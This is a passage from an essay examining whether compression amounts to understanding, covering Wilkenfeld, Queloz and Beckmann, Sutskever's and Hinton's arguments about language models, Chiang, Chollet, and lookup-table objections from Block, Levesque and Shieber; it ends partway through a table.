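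The opposite worry is that scientists who depend on calculators and computers may seem to lack understanding, since they can't produce the results unaided. He points out that they usually know what kind of result to expect and how to use the machine to get it, and that they can remember results. The astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter understands a certain type of supernova largely because he remembers having done calculations on it, even if he could never have done every step in his head. Someone who only knew which button starts the program would understand very little. This seems right, and it follows from giving people credit only for the representation and process they have themselves.

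### Useless compressions and the restriction to persons

Some compressions give no understanding, such as when someone remembers a quick rule for a run of similar symbols that happens to appear in a proof and learns the rest by rote. Wilkenfeld agrees, but replies that his definition is about persons. A computer could easily store a proof by its patterns of symbols, but it would be very surprising if a person could. He thinks the compressions that people find useful mostly do improve understanding. Even knowing that the next patch of paint is probably blue can matter for understanding Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*.

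An identity claim has to hold in every case, not just mostly, and people do use compressions that teach them nothing. Many pupils remember the colours of the rainbow as the name "Roy G. Biv", which is shorter than the list and regenerates it accurately when the initials are expanded. In a context where the order of the colours is useful information, the definition seems to imply that these pupils understand the order better than those who learned the list by heart, but they don't, or only in a very thin sense. Wilkenfeld could say that a context in which we care about understanding will call for more information than the list, such as how the angle of the light affects its colour. But then the choice of context would separate understanding from mere recall, which he wanted compression to do.

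He gives a similar answer to a question about fitting curves. Suppose 22 data points lie near a quadratic curve, with some random error. A much more complicated curve, of degree ten, may describe these points more compactly than the quadratic plus a list of 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives more understanding of these points alone. The quadratic is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world, because it predicts new points better.

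His definition covers only persons, so the fact that a language model compresses text doesn't show, on his account, either that the model understands or that it doesn't. Someone could replace "person" with "system", but the restriction to persons is what excluded useless compressions, which machines are good at producing. An account that covers machines needs another way to separate the compressions that give understanding from those that don't.

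### The Sheffer stroke

Logic provides a harder case, in which the shorter theory seems worse for understanding. The Sheffer stroke is a logical connective, and $A \uparrow B$ means "not both $A$ and $B$". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke* describes it as functionally complete, meaning that it can define every other connective, including "and", "or" and "not". In 1917 Jean Nicod derived all of propositional logic from a single axiom written with the stroke.

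The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this against unificationism in 1993. A system built on the stroke is more unified than one with several connectives and axioms, but it's much harder to understand. The table shows how the lengths of some simple statements change when they are written with the stroke, counting letters and connectives but not brackets.

| Statement | Written with strokes | Symbols, ordinary notation | Symbols, strokes |
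|---|---|---|---|
| not A | $A \uparrow A$ | 2 | 3 |
| if A then B | $A \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$ | 3 | 5 |
| A or B | $(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$ | 3 | 7 |
| A if and only if B | $(A \uparrow B) \uparrow ((A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B))$ | 3 | 11 |

Wilkenfeld replies that unificationists left out whether people can use a representation. For most of us, he says, learning the stroke system is brute memorisation, not compression. In the terms of his definition, we have a short representation but no good process for unpacking it. His account is right about most people, and it also implies that someone fluent in strokes would understand logic better than the rest of us do.

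Queloz and Beckmann reply with the two-part description. The stroke shortens $L(M)$ by reducing the list of connectives to one, but it lengthens $L(D \mid M)$, because every ordinary argument takes more symbols to write. They call this a "false economy". They add that the verdict depends on the task, since the discovery that one connective suffices is a real advance for someone who wants to understand logic itself rather than reason with it.

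Their reply is more precise, but it works only if we count symbols as a person would write them. The stroke version of "A or B" mentions A twice and B twice, and a good encoder would remove that repetition. It could translate every stroke formula into ordinary notation before encoding it, and would only need to store a short, fixed list of translations. With enough formulas, the best codes for the two systems would be about equally long, so ideal code length gives little reason to prefer ordinary notation. Using only the stroke reduces the number of connectives but makes more work for people, who have to write out the longer formulas and keep them in mind. Both replies therefore depend on the limits of human minds.

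Wilkenfeld mentions a related case without the unfamiliar symbol. Frege's system of logic used only "not" and "if–then", yet natural deduction, a later system with more rules, seems to have helped people understand logic. The reply from $L(D \mid M)$ fits this case well, because proofs in natural deduction are usually shorter, and the length they save soon exceeds the length the extra rules add.

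### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann's own account, in a draft from September 2026, starts by comparing two ways of compressing the records of planetary positions that Tycho Brahe made over two decades. Johannes Kepler compressed them into three laws of planetary motion, which greatly advanced our understanding of the planets. A clever stenographer could also compress the records by inventing shorthand for recurring terms, but this would not advance our understanding of the planets at all.

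They explain the difference by what each compression lets someone predict. Kepler's laws and a few observations of Venus give its position on later days. The shorthand might work on another catalogue with the same notation, but it won't help anyone find Venus. The stenographer saves bits on the wording of each catalogue entry, and Kepler saves them on the measured positions. The total length of the compressed catalogue combines the two savings, so we can't tell from it which one someone has achieved.

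A program that makes .zip files is like the stenographer. It exploits repeated strings and common symbols, which lets it predict what comes next in the file but nothing about the file's subject. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is "promiscuous", meaning that the same data can be compressed by capturing very different structures. Anyone who compresses the data has captured some structure, but to find out what they understand, we have to ask whether that structure belongs to the domain or to the notation.

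They define a cognitive system as understanding a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is "structure-sensitive" and makes data from that domain easier to predict and compress. A mental model is an internal representation whose parts relate to one another roughly as the parts of the domain do. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but a mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid cools the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so the mechanic can work out which repair will help. The model constitutes understanding, and compression is an effect of having the model, its "representational shadow".

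The definition uses "cognitive system" where Wilkenfeld uses "person", so it can apply to machines. It excludes useless compressions by requiring the model to be of the right domain. But the draft doesn't specify what makes a system cognitive. If a .zip program counted as cognitive, it would presumably understand something about patterns of symbols, and anyone who finds that absurd would need to add a condition to the definition.

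Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, offers a more explicit way to combine structure with compression. He represents a person's understanding as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and its object as another graph. The match between the two graphs measures accuracy, and the density of connections in the first measures depth. He also distinguishes compression that allows exact recovery from summarising, which keeps only the features that matter for some purpose, and notes that earlier work on compression and understanding did not separate them. The distinction matters because much of what we call understanding looks like summarising. Kepler's laws reproduce Brahe's catalogue only with a list of deviations from them, and someone who understands the planets doesn't need to remember Brahe's measurement errors.

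### Trading simplicity against prediction

Queloz and Beckmann turn the two-part description into an objective that people pursue when they form mental models. They look for the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction of unseen data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the model's simplicity matters. If $\lambda = 1$ and the data have already been collected, this is the ordinary minimum description length principle. People have to learn from past data, so they risk mistaking accidents for patterns. Judging models by future data also deals with the 22 points more directly than Wilkenfeld does, because a curve that fits the errors will predict new points badly.

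The weather record shows the effect of $\lambda$. The 50-bit rule left 469 bits for the data. Suppose a more elaborate rule took 150 bits to state and left 400, and that each rule would do as well on another record of the same length. With $\lambda = 1$, the simple rule has the lower total, 519 bits against 550, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the elaborate rule does, 475 against 494. Someone who cared only about prediction would set $\lambda$ to zero and accept a model of any size.

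The authors use the two terms to sort understanding into four forms.

| Form of understanding | Model | Predictive power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Complex | Low | Brahe's observations |
| Schematic | Simple | Low | A historian's grasp of a period |
| Elegant | Simple | High | Newton's laws |
| Opaque | Complex | High | Deep learning systems, large climate models |

They think human understanding tends towards the elegant form partly because people have to demonstrate what they understand and teach it to others. A system that only has to predict will tend towards opaque understanding, with a model too complicated for anyone to read.

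"Opaque understanding" is a significant concession to people who think large models understand, because it allows a system to understand a domain without having a short description of it. Llama 2, which predicts Wikipedia text well but takes up far more space than it saves, would be a candidate if its predictions rely on the structure of what the text describes. But it's hard to say how deep such understanding would be. The definition makes understanding deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to more data. An opaque model is poorly compressed but may do very well on the other two. Only $\lambda$ determines how these trade off, and Queloz and Beckmann allow it to vary with the purpose. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set it higher than an ethnographer interested in the details of one culture. So there may be no single answer to whether a large model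 understands a subject more deeply than someone who has learned a few good principles.

### Understanding that nobody can state

Aristotle thought that a person with practical wisdom sees what to do in a particular case without applying explicit rules. Master craftsmen and experienced judges seem similar, as do chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex and often can't say how. If these people understand something that no principle captures, they look like counterexamples to the necessity claim.

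Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model can be tacit, like a chess grandmaster's sense of a position, which shows in her play even if she can't put it into words. They also argue that a wise person must be compressing, because nobody stores every detail of every predicament and because wisdom transfers to new cases. They count a wise person's sense of what a situation calls for as a kind of prediction. They also say that compression comes in degrees, so practical wisdom can be less compressed than physics and still count as understanding.

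The point about tacit models seems right. Someone who can't state a rule may still have a compact representation, just as a reader who can't produce a compressed file may still have compact knowledge of English.

The argument from transfer is weaker. A judge could remember every case she has ever heard and decide each new one by finding the most similar old one. Her judgement would transfer to new cases, but her model would be as long as the full record of her old ones. She would compress in one sense, because predicting the right decisions would let her encode them in fewer bits, making $L(D \mid M)$ small, but $L(M)$ would be enormous. So the transfer of practical wisdom supports the necessity claim only if "compression" means prediction, and it doesn't show that a wise person's model is short. Real judges forget a great deal, which suggests that they keep something smaller, but this fact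 about human memory doesn't show that wisdom requires a smaller model.

A sense of what a situation calls for is also hard to score as a prediction. A forecast of rain has a code length because everyone can see whether it rained. People may disagree about what a family quarrel called for long after it ends, and without agreed data, nobody can calculate how well a wise person compresses the data. These cases then fail to refute the necessity claim mainly because nobody can test it on them.

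### Does the rival account give up the identity claim?

Queloz and Beckmann say that compression is not identical with comprehension. But their definition of understanding mentions compression, which raises the question of how far their view differs from the one they reject.

Mentioning compression adds little to the definition. Whatever predicts data can compress them, so a definition that mentioned only prediction would cover exactly the same systems. It would still guarantee that whoever understands a domain has a model that makes compression possible, so a version of the necessity claim is true by definition. Although they separate the model from the compression it enables, their view is not far from Wilkenfeld's. He never equated understanding with the act of compressing or with a compressed file. For him too, understanding is having a representation that one can unpack.

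The accounts differ over whether compression is sufficient for understanding. Wilkenfeld relies on human limitations to exclude useless compressions, whereas Queloz and Beckmann require sensitivity to domain structure. How much this requirement changes depends on what "structure-sensitive" means, and Friedman's barometer is a good test. Someone who watches a barometer can predict storms, and so can encode a record of storms in fewer bits. Unlike the stenographer, they use a regularity in the weather, not in a notation. If sensitivity to a real regularity in the domain is enough, the barometer watcher has a shallow understanding of the weather. Compressing the right data would then always bring understanding, and the identity claim would hold with a qualification about which data count.

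But they also say that a mental model must preserve enough structure to support explanation and reasoning about what would happen if things were different. On this stricter reading, supporting both is part of what makes a model count as understanding, and compression doesn't guarantee either. Someone who knows only that storms follow a falling needle can't tell whether pushing the needle up by hand would keep the storm away. On this reading, that person has compressed the record of storms without understanding the weather, so compression isn't sufficient even when it captures a regularity in the right domain. The stricter reading fits their account of mental models and their example of the mechanic, and it's the one on which they reject the identity claim.

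## The argument that language models understand because they compress

Some of the people who built today's language models think that training a model to predict text is enough to produce understanding, because predicting text very well requires understanding what it is about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, made the best-known case for this in talks and interviews in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, his former teacher, has a version that relies on a different fact about training. If either is right, good enough compression guarantees that a model has captured the structure of its domain, and the separate check that Queloz and Beckmann want is unnecessary.

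### Text as a projection of the world

People write what they do because of what has happened, what they believe and what they want. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes, Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Text comes from a process, namely people with thoughts and motives describing a world.
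2. The statistics of text depend on that process.
3. A network that keeps getting better at predicting text must eventually represent the process, because surface patterns only take it so far.
4. To represent the process well is to understand what the text is about.

Ilya Sutskever argues that the more accurately a network predicts the next word, the more it understands. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) well requires understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it.

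His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word reliably, you have to have followed the clues.

Sutskever also thinks text contains a surprising amount of information about the world. Networks trained only on text learned that red is closer to orange than to blue. They would have learned this faster by seeing, but he thinks more text can make up for this. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and needs other sources, whereas a network can read trillions.

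The third step is an empirical claim about what training does, and the fourth is a philosophical claim about what understanding is. Most of Sutskever's evidence is for the third. He cites an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and, in doing so, developed a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive. The discovery was real, but whether a review is positive affects the wording of nearly every sentence in it, far more than the identity of a murderer affects the wording of a detective novel.

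### What two datasets share

Sutskever gave a more mathematical version of the argument in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. He wanted to explain why training on one objective helps with another. In supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer, a theorem guarantees that a model will do well on new examples from the same source if it fits its training examples and has fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples. There was no comparable guarantee for learning from raw text or images without answers.

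He proposes to supply one by compressing two datasets together. Let $X$ be a large body of raw text and $Y$ the data for some task we care about. A good compressor will use patterns in $X$ to shorten its description of $Y$, so the joint description should be shorter than two separate ones. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the saving is

$$K(X) + K(Y) - K(X, Y)$$

bits, and Sutskever calls this the structure that the datasets share. Up to a small correction, $K(X,Y)$ equals $K(X) + K(Y \mid X)$, where $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $Y$ when it can consult $X$. The saving is therefore also about $K(Y) - K(Y \mid X)$, which is how much the raw text helps with the task.

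Suppose two towns each have a 1,000-day weather record that follows the same 50-bit rule, and the rule fails on 100 days in each town, with the failures in one town unrelated to those in the other. Compressed separately, the records take 519 bits each, or 1,038 in total. Compressed together, they take 50 bits for the rule and 469 for each town's misses, or 988 in total. The saving is 50 bits, exactly the length of the rule. The saving is therefore a better measure of the shared rule than the length of a single compressed file, which is mostly noise.

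But the saving doesn't always come from something worth understanding. Two copies of the same 1,000 coin tosses share about 1,000 bits, and there is nothing in them to understand. Two star catalogues written in the same shorthand share the shorthand as well as the planets. To know that a saving came from the domain, you would want $X$ and $Y$ to share little besides the domain, as with a written catalogue and a set of photographs of the sky.

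Sutskever tests the theory on images because, he admits, much of what language models do can be explained without it. For example, a model may continue a repeating pattern simply because documents that contain one will probably continue it. In 2020 OpenAI trained a Transformer to predict the next pixel of small images, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity to see whether it could name what was in the picture. The better a network predicted pixels, the better the classifier did. The approach reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and came close to the best unsupervised methods of the day on the harder ImageNet. Compressing pixels thus helped with recognising objects, which is good evidence for the third step of his argument. However, a network that can tell photographs of dogs from those of trucks still understands very little about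 dogs or trucks.

### Hinton's argument from limited storage

Hinton's better-known remark is close to Sutskever's. He tells people who dismiss chatbots as glorified autocomplete that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what someone is saying, so by training a model to predict, "you're actually forcing it to understand". The statistician Andrew Gelman replies in the blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) that he spends much of a research meeting doing glorified autocomplete himself. If an expert can produce apt remarks on autopilot, then apt remarks don't show that the speaker was thinking the problem through. Hinton could fairly reply that Gelman's autopilot works only because he already understood a lot of statistics.

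Hinton's other, more distinctive argument is that compression forces a model to find analogies. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he says he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, when it couldn't search the web. It answered that their energies and timescales are very different but both are chain reactions, because a hotter heap makes heat faster and a bomb with more neutrons makes neutrons faster. Hinton believes the model had to find this analogy during training. By his estimate it has about a trillion connections to a person's 100 trillion, yet holds thousands of times more knowledge. The efficient way to fit that in is to store the idea of a chain reaction once, and then store how each case differs.

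Sutskever argues from accurate prediction, which concerns $L(D \mid M)$, while Hinton argues from the small size of the model, $L(M)$. Hinton's premise holds up well for Llama 2, whose figures are public. Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, or very roughly 8 terabytes of text. Even at Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character, that text would take 600 gigabytes to store, more than 40 times the 14 gigabytes of the 7-billion-parameter version. So the model can't have memorised most of its training text.

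The network therefore has to find things that many texts have in common, but these need not include abstract ideas such as chain reactions. Grammar, spelling, stock phrases and web page layouts are also common to many texts, and they come up far more often. Whether the network learns an abstract idea depends on how many bits the idea saves. The compost heap example is a single anecdote, and no one in that conversation, including Hinton, could check whether someone had already written the comparison down.

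Hinton also disagrees with most critics about how people understand language. R&D World reports him as saying that we understand language "in much the same way as these large language models", and that he built his first small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean. Someone who accepts that theory doesn't need a further argument to get from predicting language to understanding it, which critics who reject the theory will still want.

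### How much is the murderer's name worth?

Sutskever's mathematical guarantee concerns an ideal compressor. For any compressor $C$ that can run on a computer,

$$K(X) \le |C(X)| + |C| + \text{a constant}$$

where $|C(X)|$ is the size of its output and $|C|$ the length of its program. The shortest program for $X$ can't be much longer than "run $C$ backwards on this file", so no real compressor beats the ideal one by more than its own length. But the ideal compressor isn't computable, as Sutskever says repeatedly. His bridge to real networks is that a neural network is a small computer, and that training searches over the programs it can run. Bigger networks should therefore come closer to the ideal.

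That may be true, but Sutskever offers it in the talk as an analogy, and says it still takes a lot of hand-waving. According to the forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, an audience member pointed out that the analogy fails in one respect, because the order of the data matters when you train a network but makes no difference to the ideal compressor. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei try to make the connection formal, and argue that minimising training loss approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs by their length. To support Sutskever's conclusion, though, a result like this would have to show how close the approximation is and where the remaining error lies, since a model can be very close to ideal on average and still miss the thing we wanted it to understand.

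Solving the mystery in a detective novel would barely improve a model's compression of the text. At 0.6 bits per character, a novel of about 430,000 characters compresses to roughly 260,000 bits. Suppose there are eight suspects, and a model that has followed the prose but not the clues gives each a probability of 1/8. It then needs 3 bits to encode the culprit's name, while a model that had solved the case and was certain of the answer would need none. Those 3 bits are about 0.001% of the total. Predicting the ordinary prose 1% better would save 2,600 bits, more than 800 times as much.

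A model could compress a detective novel better than another model and still fail to identify the culprit. Total code length is therefore a very poor measure of whether a model follows plots, and a model that compresses novels well may not understand what happens in them.

The calculation doesn't show that real models fail to follow plots, and it probably understates how many bits solving the case saves. A reader who knows the murderer can better predict the confession, the arrest and perhaps some of the lies told earlier. If that saved half a bit on each of 100 other words, the saving would rise to 53 bits, which is still only 0.02% of the total.

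A better reply on Sutskever's behalf is that a model reads many books. Saving 3 bits on each of 10,000 detective novels saves 30,000 bits, a little under 4 kilobytes. If we count the size of the model, machinery for solving mysteries improves compression only if it takes up less than that, which seems very little space. But hardly any of that machinery would be specific to mysteries. Keeping track of who knew what, who wanted what and who is lying also helps to predict court reports, history, gossip and office email, and the savings across all of those could be many times the size of the machinery. I think the most plausible defence of the third step is that a predictor learns to reason about people because it can use the same reasoning almost everywhere. This defence is weaker for knowledge that is difficult to acquire and rarely useful.

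A model could also name the culprit from memory, since many web pages give away the endings of famous novels. Storing which of eight suspects did it takes 3 bits and saves 3 bits when predicting the name, so memorising gains nothing under the two-part accounting. But developers minimise log-loss, which doesn't count the model's size, so only the network's limited capacity discourages memorising. Hinton's argument therefore supports Sutskever's here. The possibility of memorising is also a reason to test a model on novels that came out after its training ended, and to measure the code length of the culprit's name rather than of the whole book.

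### What the experiments measured

The experiments people cite for the argument mostly measure total code length. Delétang and colleagues found that large language models trained mainly on text compress images and sound competitively. They cut photographs into grey patches of 32 by 64 pixels, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, compressed these to under half their original size. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. Chinchilla compressed recorded speech to about a fifth of its original size, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

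I doubt that this is the test I suggested above, in which two datasets describe the same world in different notations, though it looks like it. A patch of 2,048 grey pixels rarely shows enough of anything for facts about dogs or houses to help, while a predictor that uses the fact that neighbouring pixels have similar brightness will do well. More likely, training on text taught the model to pick up patterns quickly from whatever comes before. That ability is impressive and useful, but it isn't knowledge of what the pictures show.

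The comparison with PNG also leaves out the size of the model, which made a large difference in the earlier example of Llama 2 compressing a gigabyte of text. Delétang and colleagues conclude more generally that when the model is counted, which log-loss alone doesn't do, the best model size depends on how much data there is to compress, and scaling up without more data eventually makes the total larger.

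Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared how well language models compress text with how well they perform on other tasks, which makes theirs the most relevant of the early results. They measured how many bits per character about 30 public models each needed for text they were unlikely to have trained on, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. The relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area (negative because models that needed fewer bits scored higher).

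A correlation that strong supports the claim that compression is evidence of understanding, at least if the benchmarks measure understanding at all. It doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores. The models differed in size and in the quantity and quality of their training data, and increasing any of these would improve both compression and test scores.

To separate the two, you would need to hold those things fixed, and Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) come close in *Information Abundance Paradox*. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of books, and varied only the context window, the length of text a model can see at once. The models predicted new text best with a window of around 8,192 tokens. Their scores on language-understanding tests and on multiple-choice questions without supporting documents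 peaked at around 2,048, so between those two window sizes, models that predicted better scored worse on the tests.

Their explanation is that a model has less need to store information it can find in its context. They show mathematically that a longer context can lower, but never raise, the minimum amount of information a model must hold in its parameters to reach a given accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained existing models of up to 14 billion parameters on questions paired with documents. When more of the training documents were relevant, the models did better on tests with helpful documents and worse on tests with none. The researchers also suggest that the early peak could have arisen because the test questions were short. For that reason, and because all the models they trained from scratch were tiny by current standards, I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. But the result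 does show that prediction can improve without test scores improving, even when the data and the model's size stay the same.

Other follow-ups assume the correlation and use it. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures how well a model compresses text relative to the computation it needs. Larger models in a series compress better but need more computation, and the ratio stays roughly constant within the series, so one can use it to compare developers or to predict how a model of another size will perform. This is a good use of compression as a sign of ability, and it does not depend on any view of what ability is.

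*Understanding Is Compression*, a 2024 preprint by Ziguang Li and colleagues, makes the stronger claim in its title. They used large generative models to compress text, images, audio and video without loss. The journal version, *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025), reports files about half the size that standard methods produce for images, audio and video, and nearly a third of the size for text. Li and colleagues conclude that the better a model understands data, the better it compresses them. But they infer the understanding from the compression, and without an independent measure of understanding, the experiment can't show how the two are related. Computer scientists seem increasingly willing to equate them, and Queloz and Beckmann quote Zhang and Liu (2025) as writing that "to understand is to compress".

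### Chiang's blurry JPEG

The writer Ted Chiang accepts that language models compress but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. His essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (*The New Yorker*, February 2023) begins with an incident from 2013, when a German construction company noticed that its Xerox photocopier was changing the floor plans it copied. Three rooms had different areas on the original, but on the copy all three were labelled 14.13 square metres. To save memory, the copier had stored a single version of labels that looked alike. The copies were sharp, so the errors were hard to notice.

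Chiang thinks that ChatGPT does something similar with the web. It keeps much of the information but not the exact words, and fills the gaps with plausible text. The facts it invents are the same kind of error as the copier's. He adds that the loss of exact wording is part of why ChatGPT impresses us. We suspect rote learning when a student repeats the textbook word for word, but we think she has understood it when she puts it in her own words. A lossy compressor can't repeat its source word for word, so its paraphrases look like understanding.

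Chiang's point is about what a language model retains of its training text, which is certainly lossy. One reply is that language models are lossless compressors, as the Hutter Prize and the experiments above demonstrate. But the compression is exact only when an encoder sends corrections along with the model, and someone who chats with the model gets it without them.

A second reply seems to me much stronger. Understanding often involves throwing away detail, as Kepler did with Brahe's measurement errors, but it matters which details are lost. The photocopier lost the difference between two rooms, which the floor plan was meant to show. A model that forgot the wording of a proof but kept the idea would be doing what Wilkenfeld's logician does.

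Chiang largely agrees with Sutskever. Both think that compressing arithmetic well enough would require understanding it. Chiang says the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The two men disagree about whether the models of early 2023 had reached that understanding. Chiang concluded that ChatGPT's model at the time hadn't found the principles, because it got sums with large numbers wrong.

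The essay is out of date on that question. GPT-4 came out a month later, and its skill at mathematics was one of the things that surprised Sutskever. Models have improved enormously since, but not all of the improvement supports the argument from compression, because developers no longer rely on prediction alone. They also reward models for solving problems and let them use calculators and write programs. A model that learned to add by being marked right or wrong didn't learn it by compressing the web. So most of the recent evidence about what language models can do is weaker than it first appears as evidence of what prediction alone can teach.

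### Chollet and the cost of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued publicly against equating intelligence with compression. He thinks intelligence concerns how a system copes with situations it hasn't met, rather than how well it compresses data it already has. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. Skill at a task isn't enough to show intelligence, because a system with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge can become highly skilled at one task while having almost no ability to learn another.

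The theory can answer part of this objection. The objection applies to a finished model's score, which doesn't reflect how the model learned. Prequential coding avoids this problem because the learner has to encode each piece of data before learning from it. Suppose two learners both find the 50-bit weather rule, one after 100 days and the other after 900. Each uses 1 bit a day until it finds the rule and 0.469 bits a day afterwards. Over 1,000 days, the quick learner uses about 522 bits and the slow one about 947, so compression measured this way does favor efficient learning.

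A good compression score on a fixed body of text doesn't tell you how many bits a model would need for tasks unlike those it has seen, which are the tasks Chollet cares about. Sutskever's $K(Y \mid X)$ could in principle capture this, since a system that learns a new task $Y$ easily from past experience $X$ has a short description of $Y$ given $X$. But while an ideal compressor would find whatever in $X$ bears on $Y$, it is still an open question how well real networks do this when $Y$ is really new.

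Sutskever has become less optimistic about that. When he returned to Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. His 2023 argument was about what continually improving prediction eventually leads to, so he wasn't retracting it. But the models he was describing already predicted text far better than the ones he had in mind when he first made it.

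Intelligence and understanding are different, since a person can understand chemistry thoroughly and be slow to learn chess. This distinction limits Chollet's objection, but it helps a defender of the argument less when the unfamiliar cases belong to the same subject. Queloz and Beckmann argue that we have a concept of understanding largely to pick out people whose competence will survive unfamiliar conditions, such as a pilot who can handle an emergency the simulator never covered. A model that predicts everything ever written about flying but handles a new kind of emergency badly has a gap in its understanding of flying, and its average code length on existing text may hardly reflect that gap.

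## The lookup-table objection and the reply from size

A model's average code length measures how well it predicts, but not how it arrives at its predictions. The model could work out its answers or look them up, and a judge who sees only the answers can't tell which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores all its answers. He used it to argue against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything people type to it. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, so the argument applies to understanding too.

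### Aunt Bertha on tape

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers with unlimited time could therefore list every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. Block suggests that they write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A machine keeps the list on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

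The judge gets a sensible reply to everything, yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

The argument doesn't depend on the programmers. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by cosmic accident, because all it does is match strings. He concludes that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, since two systems can have the same actual and potential behaviour although only one is intelligent. He thinks the table's processing lacks a certain "richness", though he admits that he can't say much about what that is. He allows that intelligent beings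 could process information differently from people.

Someone who thinks understanding is compression can compare Block's machine to Wilkenfeld's student with the memorised proof, since it can produce a conversation only because it has stored the whole of it. In the two-part description, $L(D \mid M)$ is tiny but $L(M)$ is astronomical, so the total is far longer than a literal copy of any conversation the machine has. On this view, Block is right about the machine, and what it lacks is compression.

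Sutskever's argument only works if the size of the model counts. A table that paired every possible text with the correct probabilities for the next word would predict as well as any predictor could. If size didn't count, the argument would imply that this table understands more than any trained network.

### Adding size to the test

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997), the computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed making size part of the Turing test. A program would have to talk like a person and also show that it holds its knowledge in compressed form. Block's table could not meet the second requirement. The title of the 1998 version accurately calls the extension "non-behavioural", since a judge can't tell a program's length from its replies.

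*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, uses addition, a much simpler task than conversation, to show how quickly lookup tables become impossibly large. Levesque was answering John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following a book. In Levesque's version, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up their sums in Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and each later number to find the next level down, then copies out the sum printed at the end.

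Book A needs $10^{200}$ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, and most estimates are nearer $10^{80}$. Storing only some of the answers doesn't help. A book with $10^{20}$ entries would be at the limit of what anyone could build, and it would have a one in $10^{180}$ chance of covering a random list.

Book B is a pamphlet containing four short procedures and a 10-by-10 table of the sums of single digits. The first procedure looks up two digits in the table. The second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit number. The third uses the second to add up a column of twenty digits, together with whatever carried over from the previous column. The fourth works through the columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. Levesque claims that someone who memorises Book A is not adding, but someone who memorises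 Book B has learned to add.

The two-part description gives the same ranking. A 12-digit answer takes about 40 bits to write out. If Book B has 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, it is 24,000 bits long, which is shorter than the written-out answers once there are more than 600 of them. Book A would be about $4 \times 10^{201}$ bits long, and nobody will ever do enough sums for the answers to reach that length.

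### How long could a table keep talking?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out the corresponding limit for conversation. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that English carries about 5 bits a word, which comes to $\beta \approx 16.7$ bits a second. A conversation of $t$ seconds can then go in about $2^{\beta t}$ ways, and a table needs at least a bit for each. If a sphere of radius $r$ can hold $\alpha r^3$ bits, the longest conversation it can support is

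$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

Because of the logarithm, doubling the storage adds only another 0.06 seconds. In most of his calculations, Shieber assumes a very generous storage density of one bit per Planck volume, a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across.

| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The visible universe, one bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds |
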